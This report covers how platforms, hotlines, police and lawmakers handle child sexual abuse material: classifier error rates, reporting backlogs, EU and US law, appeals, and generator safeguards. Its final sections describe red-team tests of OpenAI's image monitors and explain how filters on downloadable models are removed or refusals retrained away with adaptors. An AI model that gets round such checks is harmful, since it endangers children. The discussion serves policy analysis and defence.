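TaskUs, a company that supplies moderators to other firms, followed 311 of its moderators through a resilience programme held during paid working hours. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) reports that secondary trauma did not rise significantly over up to 16 months in the job, while burnout got slightly worse. There was no comparison group, so the results cannot show whether the programme helped or had no effect. Only 131 people remained in the data at the last stage, and the employer ran both the programme and the study.

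Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues report a stricter test of blurring in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (2026). They randomly assigned 309 people to moderate disturbing images in their original form, blurred or in greyscale. The three groups had similar changes in mood and anxiety, and similar numbers of unwanted memories of the images. In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format. Seventy per cent chose the original images, and those who chose blurring or greyscale fared no better.

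The participants were online volunteers doing a task of about half an hour, not moderators with years on the job, so the experiments can't rule out that blurring helps over time. But blurring may also have a drawback, since people who saw blurred images said they put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details.

In an earlier study that Lewitzka and colleagues review, real moderators used greyscale and blurring for two weeks each. Greyscale improved positive mood, blurring reduced it, and neither changed negative mood. Moderators also found blurring frustrating. For CSAM, it could hide the details that distinguish a 17-year-old from a young adult, so reviewers need to be able to switch it off. Greyscale is easier to justify as an option because it keeps shapes clear.

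### The tips that investigators called junk

Platforms' reports create work for the hotlines and police who receive them. In February 2026, US investigators testified in New Mexico that many of the tips they received from Meta were "junk", and one office said the number of tips it received had doubled from 2024 to 2025.

Other states have had steep increases. Indiana's task force received 29,635 tips in 2025, 38% more than the year before, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *As online child exploitation tips climb, Indiana governor calls for tougher controls* (2026). In Wisconsin, tips rose from 4,671 in 2021 to 19,767 in 2025, an average increase of about 43% a year (Wisconsin DOJ, 2026). If Indiana's officers spent ten minutes reading each tip, the reading alone would take almost 5,000 hours a year, the full-time work of about three people.

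NCMEC had similar complaints. In March 2026 it sent Grassley a letter about eight companies that had together filed 81% of the previous year's reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises the letter:

| Company | Reports in 2025 | NCMEC's main complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | nearly 11 million | Poor quality in nearly 1.2 million reports of enticement and trafficking, duplicates, and violent content unrelated to children |
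| TikTok | over 3.6 million | Routine reports of content unrelated to child exploitation |
| Snapchat | over 752,000 | Police could not act on over 80% of the reports on which they gave feedback |
| Discord | nearly 490,000 | Missing account or location details, and unrelated adult and gory content |

The Snapchat figure covers only reports that drew feedback, and police may be more likely to comment on bad ones. Many of the complaints also concern chats, so they are weak evidence of how accurate image classifiers are. But they do show that detection can expand faster than anyone can use the results.

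Meta replied to NCMEC's criticisms in its May letter, saying it was disappointed by how NCMEC had described its reporting. It attributed the surge in enticement reports partly to the REPORT Act, the 2024 law that extended the reporting duty to enticement and child sex trafficking. It said a wave of duplicates in mid-2025 came from wider scanning on Instagram, and the violent content from a fault in how its software bundled files. Meta says it has fixed both problems.

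Meta also blames NCMEC for part of the burden. In September 2025 the two organisations agreed on a new category for reports of less serious sexualised conversations, so that NCMEC would not send them straight to the task forces. Meta says it discovered in January 2026 that a coding error at NCMEC was sending them there anyway. Fixing the error cut the number of non-CSAM reports reaching the task forces by about 45%, according to Meta.

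The REPORT Act clearly explains some of the growth. Across all companies, enticement reports rose by 158% in 2025 and trafficking reports by 323%, and NCMEC says the Act affected both. But a wider duty to report does not explain duplicates or irrelevant gore. Meta can be right that the law increased the number of reports, and investigators can also be right that many of Meta's reports were hard to use.

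Meta uses a classifier to identify users who claim to be adults but are probably children. Police told Meta that its reports did not adequately explain why it thought a user was a child, so they could not get a judge's permission to request records. Meta has since added more explanation and at least 30 messages of conversation to its text-based reports. An image classifier's score will likewise be of little use to investigators without the evidence behind it.

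Even accurate reports can be hard to rank. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* (April 2024) draws on interviews with 66 people in technology companies, law enforcement and civil society. It describes two reports that each concern one person uploading one illegal file. One investigation goes nowhere and the other uncovers a child whom the uploader is still abusing, but the officer could not have known from the reports which to open first. Each useless report therefore makes an urgent one more likely to wait.

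### Why companies report too much

Companies can be fined for not reporting, so they send in borderline images too, Shelby Grossman, one of the Stanford researchers, told journalists in The Star's *Report urges fixes to online child exploitation CyberTipline* (2024). Police then receive pictures of people they consider "definitely adults".

The previous section's rule for choosing a threshold shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose an unnecessary report costs a company $1, while failing to report an illegal image costs it an average of $1,000 in fines and bad publicity. The company should then report anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being illegal. If it also had to pay $60 for the police time used by each unnecessary report, the threshold would rise to nearly 6%. Counting the harm to a child from a missed case would lower the threshold again, but the company's own costs include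 neither that harm nor the police time.

At $20 an hour, the 833 hours of daily review in the worked example would also cost the platform about $6 million a year. If the platform reported every flag without review, it would save that money, but NCMEC and the police would have to sort the flags. They know less about the user, and US police may need a warrant to open a file that nobody at the company has viewed.

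Filing many reports can also make a company look good. NCMEC complained to Grassley that many companies publicise how many reports they file without disclosing that millions lack basic information. NCMEC can't simply tell companies what to report, because a US court has ruled that it acts as part of the government. The Stanford Internet Observatory says this makes NCMEC hesitant even to put best practices in writing.

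Public pressure seems to have worked better. Grassley opened an inquiry into the eight companies in April 2026, and by August NCMEC said that all of them had significantly improved their reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon had reviewed its 1.1 million reports and found that 99.6% were false positives. It now has people check what it detects on the public web before reporting it. This suggests that many of the bad reports were avoidable, but the companies improved them only after a Senate inquiry, which hundreds of smaller companies have not faced.

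ROOST points out that reports may rise as more organisations get better tools, even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

### Is a real child in danger?

When police receive a photograph of an unknown child being abused, they try to find the child. If the image may be synthetic, they also have to work out whether the child exists.

Even when investigators establish that someone used AI, the image may be an altered picture of a real child, perhaps one the offender knows. NCMEC says more than 275 victims of AI-generated CSAM have been identified since 2023. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* points out that alteration can also erase details investigators would have used to identify the child or find where the picture was taken.

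The IWF warns that separating synthetic images from photographs takes significant time and delays help for children in immediate danger. Investigators may dismiss a photograph of a real child as synthetic, or spend weeks looking for a child who does not exist. Neither the IWF nor *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* gives a figure for the hours lost, so the size of the problem is still uncertain.

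NCMEC's staff classed about 158,000 files as AI-generated over three years. If each decision took ten minutes, that would be roughly 9,000 hours of work a year, enough for about five full-time analysts. This is a small part of NCMEC's work, but specialist teams can be tiny. The US Homeland Security department's Cyber Crimes Center has only seven full-time analysts working to identify victims, according to The Washington Times (2026).

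The calculation leaves out doubt about genuine photographs, which may become the larger burden. As generators improve, investigators have to ask whether any realistic picture of a child they don't recognise is genuine or AI-generated. Missing labels make this harder, because an unlabelled image could be either. Companies labelled only a small fraction of the AI-generated files that NCMEC later identified, and IWF analysts record an image as AI-generated only when its source or the data attached to the file indicates it.

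A classifier that flags AI-generated images could help investigators decide what to examine first, but letting it close a case would be dangerous. If it wrongly labelled 5% of genuine photographs as synthetic, then out of 1,000 photographs of real abuse, investigators would leave 50 until last. Dismissing a real photograph can leave a child with an abuser, which is worse than wasting time looking for a child who doesn't exist. Police should therefore assume that the child is real unless there is good evidence that the image is wholly synthetic.

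The same doubt can arise in court, where a defendant may claim that a genuine photograph was AI-generated. The IWF calls this the "deepfake defence" and says such arguments are still limited in cases of child sexual abuse. If they become common, investigators who have already found the child may also have to prove that the photograph is real.

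## Legal rights when a machine flags an unseen image

When a classifier flags a private photograph, a stranger may look at it, the company may close the owner's account, and the police may open the file. Different laws govern each step. Lawmakers and judges developed many of the rules with hash matching in mind, where a person has already judged the image. They are still working out what should change when nobody has judged it.

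### May platforms look for new material at all?

In the United States, private companies may scan users' images without a warrant because the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, restricts only the government. This also gives Congress a reason to leave scanning voluntary. If Congress ordered companies to search, courts might treat them as agents of the government, and the scan itself could then require a warrant.

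EU law protects the confidentiality of private messages, even from the company that carries them. The ePrivacy Directive has covered messaging apps and webmail since December 2020, so companies need an exemption to scan messages on these services. A temporary law provided one from 2021 but was due to expire on 3 April 2026.

In March 2026 the European Parliament backed extending the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive until August 2027, but mainly for known material. Its press release on the vote, *Child sexual abuse online*, says companies could look only for material already identified as CSAM, or flagged by a user or a specialist organisation. Members also wanted scanning to target people whom a judicial authority reasonably suspected of a connection with CSAM. According to Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026), companies could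 search for unidentified material only in targeted cases, after a concrete report, so they could not have run a classifier on everyone's messages.

Talks with the Council, which represents the national governments, failed. A later update to *CSAM Regulation* (Pingen, 2025) notes that Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228 on 26 March, and the exemption lapsed after 3 April.

Parliament voted again in July. Birgit Sippel, the member leading Parliament's work on the text, said a clear majority still wanted to limit scanning to known material, but amendments at that stage needed more votes than usual, Bertuzzi and Genovese report in *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*. The amendment that passed excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The Council adopted the text on 23 July, with 25 governments in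 favour, one against and one abstaining. It applies until 3 April 2028.

#### How the July law treats new material

The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) contains the text that both sides accepted. It lets companies detect both known and previously unidentified CSAM, but they may not report previously unidentified material to the police or a hotline "without prior human confirmation". The text sets no such condition for known material.

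The law therefore treats a match and a classifier's estimate differently, which makes sense because classifiers are wrong much more often. In the worked example with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, someone would have to check each of about 100,000 flags a day before the platform could report it. But the rule depends on companies matching strictly. Amazon's false reports came from a loose hash threshold, and a company that treated such matches as known material could still report them without checking them.

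The law's rule on human confirmation suggests that lawmakers meant to allow image classifiers, because the rule would have little purpose for images if companies could only look for known ones. The introductory notes are weak evidence against this reading, since they mention hashing for images and videos but classifiers only for text and traffic data.

Companies must also use the least intrusive technology available, keep errors as low as possible, and consult a data protection authority before using a tool. Those already using one have eight months to complete the consultation if they start it promptly. The law sets no maximum error rate, but it requires companies to publish the errors of each technology, and the European Commission must design a standard form for this. A good form could make the figures comparable, unlike those from 2023 and 2024, when companies measured their errors in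 incompatible ways. The first reports are due in early 2027.

#### The permanent law

The EU has been debating a permanent law since May 2022, when the Commission proposed letting authorities order companies to scan messages, including encrypted ones. According to Pingen, the Council's position of November 2025 dropped compulsory scanning but would permanently allow voluntary scanning. It would also create an EU Centre to maintain a central database for recognising verified CSAM.

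Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that Parliament insists any search must target individual users, have a judge's approval and cover only known material. His *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026) reports that a sixth round of talks in late September produced no agreement on scanning private chats.

The governments also disagree among themselves. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), published by the privacy site anoni.net, summarises their positions as set out in a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November. At least nine countries want to let companies look for known material, new material and grooming. Several others want to let them look for known and new material, and some for known material only.

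Ambassadors met on 2 December, and negotiators hope to finish on 8 December. Reuter (2026) considers that far from certain in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. One idea under discussion would keep voluntary scanning and add compulsory detection orders. Ireland, which chairs the Council, has also proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could let companies check pictures on users' devices before encryption. If the talks fail, the July law remains in force until 2028.

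#### Everyone or only suspects?

Opponents of general scanning object mainly that it examines the messages of people under no suspicion. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, argues that mass surveillance remains incompatible with the rule of law even if it is voluntary for companies (quoted by Reuter). Markéta Gregorová, the Greens' negotiator in Parliament, expects courts to strike down any law that permits it. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have signed an open letter against such scanning.

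Child-protection groups worry that some victims will never be found. The IWF told the Irish government that children's safety online was at risk unless negotiators agreed on a law "without delay" (O’Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). Eurochild, a network of children's rights organisations, welcomed the Council's plan for permanent voluntary scanning but regretted that it dropped the duty to detect.

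The rarity of illegal images gives Parliament a strong argument for limiting searches to suspects. The classifier in the worked example had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but its precision was 0.9% because only one image in 100,000 was illegal. If a judge limited the search to suspects, and one in 100 of their images was illegal, the same classifier's precision would rise to 90%. Reviewers would look at about one lawful picture for every nine illegal ones, instead of 111 lawful pictures for each illegal one.

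A targeted search cannot find an abuser whom nobody suspects yet, and a flag on a new photograph may be the first sign that a child needs help. A limit to known material would exclude that photograph even if a judge had approved the search. Parliament's two conditions therefore conflict, because targeting suspects would make a classifier accurate enough to use, but the limit to known material would prevent its use.

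If lawmakers allow general scanning for new material, they could at least cap the number of lawful private pictures that reviewers may open for each illegal one they find. In the worked example, a cap of ten would rule out the classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% but permit the one with a rate of 0.001%. A regulator could enforce such a cap much more easily than a duty to keep errors low "to the maximum extent possible".

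### May police open the file without a warrant?

When a US company reports an image that none of its employees has opened, whether an officer needs a warrant to open it depends on the private-search doctrine. This doctrine allows the government to repeat a search that a private party has already made, but not to go further.

The leading case is *United States v. Jacobsen*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. Employees of a delivery company opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents. The agents could examine the package without a warrant because there was "a virtual certainty" that they would find nothing else of significance. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), by contrast, the government needed a warrant to watch boxed films because private employees had read the explicit labels on the boxes but had not watched the films.

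A hash match falls between these cases because someone has looked at the original image, but nobody has looked at the suspect's copy. Federal appeals courts, which each cover a different part of the country, have split evenly on whether that is enough.

#### The split over hash matches

The Fifth Circuit in *Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth Circuit in *Miller* (2020) let police open a file after an exact match. The Eleventh Circuit agreed in *United States v. Brillhart* (July 2026). Google had found four illegal files in Richard Brillhart's email accounts. Its employees had viewed three, and software had matched the fourth to a file that an employee had judged earlier. The court reasoned that the software had only saved one person from having to confirm what another had already concluded.

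The court also rejected a comparison with the film labels in *Walter*. A label describes what is in a box, whereas software calculates a hash from the ones and zeros that make up the picture. If an exact hash matches, opening the file should reveal nothing important that Google did not already know.

The Ninth, Second and Fourth Circuits require police to get a warrant before opening a flagged file that no person has viewed. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021), nobody at Google or NCMEC had opened the attachments before an officer did. The Second Circuit reasoned in *United States v. Maher* (2024) that privacy rights are personal. Maher could not have objected to a search of the original file, which belonged to someone else, so Google's inspection of that file could not remove his privacy rights in his own copy.

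In March 2026 the Fourth Circuit reached the same result in *United States v. Lowers*. Google had matched 156 files in an online storage account, and its reviewers had opened 31 of them. A detective then opened at least three of the others without a warrant. Google's privacy policy warned users that it might analyse their content for illegal material, but the court held that this did not let the police open the files. The court also noted that the trial court had received no evidence of how accurate Google's matching was. The court in *Brillhart* had uncontested testimony about its accuracy.

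The Eleventh Circuit was describing a cryptographic hash. A perceptual hash would also match altered copies. This difference mattered three weeks later in the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026). Google's video-matching tool could flag slightly modified videos, or videos that combined known CSAM with other material. The judges knew of no court that had applied the private-search doctrine to an inexact match, and they declined to be the first. They assumed, without deciding, that the detective had needed a warrant.

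In January 2026 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed police to view a file that Snapchat had flagged with PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026) describes the ruling as narrow.

#### What the same reasoning means for a classifier

None of these cases concerned an image that only a classifier had judged. But both sides' reasoning points towards requiring a warrant.

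| Courts | Can police open an unviewed hash match without a warrant? | What their reasoning implies for an unviewed classifier flag |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits | Yes, if the match is exact | Warrant probably needed, because the flag is much less certain and no person has judged the image |
| Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits | No | Warrant needed, because even an exact match is not enough |
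| D.C. Circuit | Undecided for inexact matches | Its doubts about altered copies apply even more strongly to new images |

Courts that accept hash matches rely on the matches' near-perfect accuracy and on an earlier human judgement. A classifier flags a new image without any earlier human judgement, and it is usually much less accurate. At fal, which hosts image generators, reviewers did not confirm 28% of the high-confidence flags as novel CSAM. An officer who opens a file that only a classifier has flagged therefore learns more about what it shows than the company knew.

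A prosecutor could still argue that flags with the highest scores are almost always right. The Eleventh Circuit expressly left open whether a private search has to involve a person, so a sufficiently accurate classifier might persuade some judges. The prosecutor would need to show that such flags were nearly always correct on the service that flagged the image. A low false-positive rate would not be enough, as the worked example showed.

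Human review therefore matters legally as well as practically. If an employee opens a picture and confirms that it appears to be CSAM, police can generally view the same picture without a warrant. According to the Eleventh Circuit, Google has an employee review any suspicious file that does not match its list. A company that skips this step saves money, but police may then need a warrant to open its report.

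To get a warrant, police must show probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime. The Second Circuit thought a hash match might well be enough. A classifier flag with a 72% chance of being right could be enough too, but one with a 0.9% chance almost certainly would not be, unless there was other evidence. A judge who sees only a score cannot tell how likely the flag is to be right. Companies should report how often reviewers confirm similar flags on their own service, and police should give the judge that figure.

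Police may also find it simpler to apply for a warrant every time. Lexipol's *Your Google Drive Is Not an Open File Cabinet*, which gives legal advice to officers, calls that the safer course. Waiting for a warrant causes delay, which is serious if a child is in danger, although US courts allow searches without a warrant in real emergencies.

#### What happens to the evidence

A person may still go to prison on evidence the police found after violating that person's rights. The Ninth Circuit overturned Luke Wilson's conviction, but according to Bloomberg Law's *Child-Porn Image-Matching Search Flouts Constitution, Court Says* (2024), the Second Circuit upheld the decision to allow the evidence against Maher. The Fourth Circuit also allowed the evidence against Nico Lowers, because police had found it months after the unlawful search and through several other steps.

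In *Johnson*, the detective opened a few of about 220 reported files before asking a judge for a warrant. The judge refused, believing the detective did not need one, so the D.C. Circuit accepted that he had acted in good faith when he opened the rest. As more courts rule on the question, officers will find it harder to say they did not know they needed a warrant.

Excluding evidence also doesn't help people whom the police never charge. In the *Lowers* investigation, police searched the home of a couple with two younger children and took ten devices, but found no CSAM on them. The files had come from the couple's adult son, who had already moved out.

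### What can a flagged person do?

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's infection because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone backed the photos up to Google. Two days later Google disabled his account, and he lost his email, contacts, family photographs and phone number. Kashmir Hill told his story in *The New York Times* in August 2022, identifying him only as Mark.

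Google's notice referred to "harmful content" without identifying the picture. Mark guessed the reason and described the infection in an appeal, which Google rejected without further explanation. San Francisco police obtained the contents of his account, investigated and concluded that no crime had occurred. He learned of the investigation that December. He sent Google the police report, but the company still refused to restore his account. He considered suing but decided it was not worth the cost of about $7,000.

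EU law now requires a human check for new material in private messages, but this would not necessarily have helped Mark, because a Google reviewer did look at his pictures after the software flagged them. The reviewer had not seen the nurse's request for the photographs. When Mark supplied that context, and later the result of a police investigation, Google had good reason to reconsider. An appeal is of little use if the second reviewer ignores new evidence and looks only at the picture.

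Mark also had few legal options. US law gives users no general right to an explanation or an appeal when a company closes their account, and it largely protects companies from lawsuits over their CyberTipline reports unless they act recklessly or with malice. Congress wanted companies to report without fear of being sued, but this protection leaves users like Mark dependent on the company's goodwill.

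#### Reasons, appeals and outside review in the EU

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to give reasons when they remove content or close an account because they believe the user broke the law or the company's rules. The company must state the facts it relied on, whether software detected the content or helped make the decision, which legal ground or company rule applies, and how the user can challenge the decision.

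Article 20 gives users at least six months to appeal to the platform free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision if the appeal provides sufficient grounds. Qualified staff must supervise appeal decisions, which cannot be made solely by automated means. This limit applies only to appeals, so software can still close an account on its own, and the user must then appeal to involve a person. The article also sets no standard for how closely that person must examine the case, so a platform might try to comply by having an employee approve nearly everything the software suggests.

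Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide. It must charge users little or nothing, and the platform must cover the user's costs if the user wins. But the decision is not binding, so the user may still have to go to court.

These bodies would normally want to see the disputed picture, but a company may be unable to send it lawfully if it could be CSAM. One solution would be for a hotline that may already hold such images to examine the picture and give the body its opinion.

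These rights also depend on where the picture was. Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, which make users' content available to the public, and exempt most small companies. Private cloud storage usually counts only as hosting. If Mark's case happened in the EU today, Google would have to give him reasons, but he might not have the right under the Digital Services Act to an appeal and outside review that someone banned over a public post would have.

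For private messages, the July law fills part of this gap. Companies must have a complaints procedure, and when they remove content or block an account, they must tell the user how to complain to the company, a data protection authority or a court. They do not have to notify anyone individually when a reviewer opens a private picture, finds it lawful and closes the case, so most people whose lawful pictures are flagged by a classifier will never know.

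#### The bans at Meta

In July 2025 the BBC reported that Instagram had wrongly accused three people of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation and banned them. Meta restored their accounts after the BBC asked about them. More than 100 others told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them, and over 27,000 people had signed a petition complaining about its automated moderation and appeals.

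These numbers do not measure how often Meta makes mistakes. Some people who complain may have broken the rules, the petition covered bans for every reason, and the BBC could not tell whether an image classifier had triggered the three bans. But it is worrying that a journalist's inquiry succeeded where ordinary appeals had failed, because most users cannot get the BBC to ask about their account.

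The available reversal figures are hard to interpret. Fewer than one in twenty appeals against Meta's CSAM decisions succeeded, which could mean that Meta was nearly always right or that its reviewers tended to repeat the first decision. According to the Commission, independent bodies under the Digital Services Act overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that they closed in the first half of 2025. But those disputes covered all kinds of content, and users are most likely to pursue cases they expect to win.

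A random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody appealed, would be much more informative. Meta could give several hundred to independent reviewers who are legally allowed to see the images. If the reviewers disagreed with 2% of the decisions, the public would have an error rate that did not depend on who had the time and confidence to complain.

#### Why a score is harder to explain than a match

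A company can explain a hash match fairly simply by saying that the file matches an item on a certain list, and that trained assessors judged that item illegal. It can't show the user the item, but police or a hotline can compare the two pictures and should quickly see if the match is wrong.

A classifier's score does not come with a comparable reason. The network combines many features to produce it, and none of them has to correspond to something a person would recognise, such as a child's age. Software can highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the score, but it cannot show whether those parts were good evidence of abuse. If Mark is told only that the classifier scored the image 0.86, he has no specific claim to answer.

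A human reviewer can give a better reason by recording what they believed the picture showed and which rule it broke. Mark could then have replied that it was a medical photograph and attached the nurse's message. If no person has reviewed the picture, the company can give little more than the name of a category, which is a poor basis for closing someone's account.

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some details. If they told every user the exact score and threshold, offenders could learn what the system misses. Detailed notices about matches could reveal which images are on a hash list. An early notice might also prompt an offender to destroy evidence before the police arrive.

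None of this justifies a notice as vague as the one Mark received. Closing an account already warns an offender, so hiding the reason may protect an investigation less than it seems to. The company could tell the user which file it acted on, which rule it applied and whether a person had reviewed the file. If it has to delay these details for an investigation, it could set a date for giving them. It could disclose the score, threshold and classifier version in confidence to a court or another authorised reviewer, who could check whether the system had worked properly without making its weaknesses public.

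### Removal on request: the Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act avoids part of this problem by starting with a complaint from the person pictured. Congress passed it in 2025 to deal with intimate images shared without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. It is separate from NCMEC's service of the same name. Since May 2026, covered platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove "any known identical copies".

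Relying on the person depicted makes sense because a classifier can't determine whether someone consented. But the duty to find copies covers only identical ones. If someone generates 50 different fake pictures of a classmate and the classmate reports one, the platform has to look for copies of that picture but not for the other 49, which the classmate also has to find and report. A platform could voluntarily use a perceptual hash to catch resized copies, but that would not find the other 49 either.

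The Act also gives the person who posted the picture little protection. It does not require platforms to offer an appeal, and it protects them from liability if they remove a lawful picture in good faith. But a platform that ignores a valid request may face action by the Federal Trade Commission. A company with only 48 hours to decide is usually safest removing the picture. That is reasonable for a fake nude of a private person, because each extra day online can hurt that person, but someone could misuse the same procedure to take down a lawful picture they dislike.

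## Stopping synthetic images at the generator, and recognising them afterwards

Hash lists, classifiers and removal requests all deal with images that already exist. A company that runs an image generator can act earlier by refusing to make an illegal image. It can also mark the images it does make, so that others can later tell where they came from. Refusing depends on whether an image would be illegal, while a mark shows only that a generator was involved. Most synthetic images are lawful and most CSAM is still photographic, so whether an image is synthetic and whether it is illegal have to be determined separately.

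### Cleaning the training data

Image generators learn from enormous collections of captioned pictures, which developers often gather from the internet with little checking. One of the best known, LAION-5B, included images of child sexual abuse. A cleaned version followed, but developers had already trained widely used models on earlier versions, as Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) point out in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*.

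Developers can check training images against hash lists and run a CSAM classifier on those that don't match. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) recommends the foundation's own hash list for the first check.

Removing every illegal image from the training data would still not guarantee a safe model. A generator can combine features that appeared only separately in its training images, such as blond hair and glasses in the experiment by Kale and colleagues. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and pornography of adults may be able to combine those too. Some developers therefore also remove adult sexual images.

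Another option is to remove pictures of children from the training data. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested this with glasses as a harmless stand-in for nudity. According to Kale and colleagues, the models could still produce children wearing glasses after 94% of the child images were removed. Removing 94% of a million pictures would leave 60,000. Other research suggests that a model needs a certain number of examples before it can combine two subjects, so the number left may matter more than the share removed.

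Nobody knows whether removing 99.9% of abuse images from the training data would be enough, and the law prevents most researchers from checking directly. Cleaning the data can't be the only safeguard, but it is still worthwhile because it keeps a model from learning from the abuse of real children.

### Checking requests and results

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes the checks around one of the most widely available generators:

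1. A language model checks the request and refuses it if it breaks the rules.
2. A second model, the monitor, checks the text and any pictures the user has supplied, including whether the two together suggest a harmful edit.
3. If the request passes, the generator makes the image.
4. The monitor checks the finished image before the user sees it.

A company that runs an image generator has more information than a platform that receives an upload, because it has the user's request as well as the picture. Its mistakes also do less damage, since a wrongly blocked user loses one new picture and no stranger has to look at a private photograph. The company can therefore block a picture at a much lower probability that it is prohibited than it would need to close an account.

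OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The tests covered two versions of the new generator (Sunburst and Flare) and the previous generator (Images 2.0).

| | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories, Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| All categories, Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| All categories, Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
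| Sexual content, Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Sexual content, Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Sexual content, Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

These failure rates come from deliberately difficult prompts, so they don't show how often ordinary use produces an unsafe image. The sexual content test was also small. Its percentages are consistent with one, two and four unsafe images shown in a set of 193 prompts. With one failure in 193, the true rate could be nearly 3%. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the old and new generators in the rate of unsafe images shown.

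The card gives no separate rate for CSAM, which OpenAI could not lawfully try to generate in the United States. It also doesn't give the share of lawful requests that the system blocks. Readers need that share as well as the last column to judge the system fairly, because a company could get the column to zero by refusing every request.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested five downloadable models without such checks. They switched off external filters, gave the models harmful prompts, and had people judge 1,500 of the images. Prompts for sexually explicit content produced harmful images 47.6% of the time, and prompts for gore did so 89.2% of the time. The prompts differed from OpenAI's, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that the checks around a generator provide much of the protection.

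The same study tested automated moderation tools on the images. The tools had high precision but low recall, and did particularly badly on hate speech and harmful stereotypes. The study didn't cover CSAM, but its results are a reason not to rely on a general moderation tool as the final check.

#### Acting on accounts

Even when the failure rate is low, someone who keeps trying becomes more likely to get an unsafe image. If each attempt had an independent 0.52% chance of producing one, the chance of getting at least one would be about 5% after ten attempts and about 41% after a hundred. Suspending an account after a few blocked requests is therefore more useful than it would seem judging by the rate for a single prompt.

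But a blocked request is weaker evidence than an illegal image, because a survivor might be writing about their own abuse, or the filter might have wrongly blocked an innocent request. A person should review the pattern of requests before the company bans or reports anyone. Kale and colleagues add that companies can direct people who try to generate illegal content to services that help them stop.

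### Models that users can download

All these checks run on the company's computers. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. The developer then can't see the requests or the images, and has no account to close. Users can also remove any filter that came with the model.

Before publishing a model, developers can train it to refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo this. Many users retrain models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small file of extra numbers, called an adaptor, that alters its calculations. Adaptors are easy to make and share. Most have ordinary purposes, such as imitating a style of painting, but offenders have trained some on abuse images or pictures of a particular child. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) mentions one web page that linked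 to models featuring the likenesses of 128 named victims.

Researchers are trying to build models that stop working properly when someone retrains them for a harmful purpose. According to Kale and colleagues, many such methods require training on the material they are meant to block, which the law rarely allows. Researchers have also barely explored how to block a combination of two subjects while letting users train on each separately.

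The websites where people share models are therefore an important place to intervene. One of them, CivitAI, has reported hundreds of thousands of new adaptors in one month. Like platforms that match images against known ones, these sites can recognise an adaptor that someone has already flagged, but not a new one, because it isn't on any list.

### Who may test a generator

Developers usually test a model for a harmful ability by asking it for harmful output. With CSAM, that test is itself a crime in the United States, whatever the tester's purpose. Kale and colleagues set out who may do what, mainly under US law:

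| | Hold CSAM | Train models on it | Generate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | In limited cases | In limited cases | No |
| Hotlines | Yes | Yes | No |
| Police | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The police are allowed to run the test but may lack the money or expertise. Developers have the expertise but not the permission, so they either test with harmless substitutes or skip the test.

British developers had a similar problem. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the law blocked companies from testing for CSAM or exposed them to significant legal risk. As a result, they could not tell when their safeguards failed.

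The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against prosecution. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. A company can't start testing until the regulations are in place and it has permission under them.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool designed to create CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence was not yet in force when the Act became law. The testing defence can also cover it, which matters because a tester may need to hold an illegal model to examine it.

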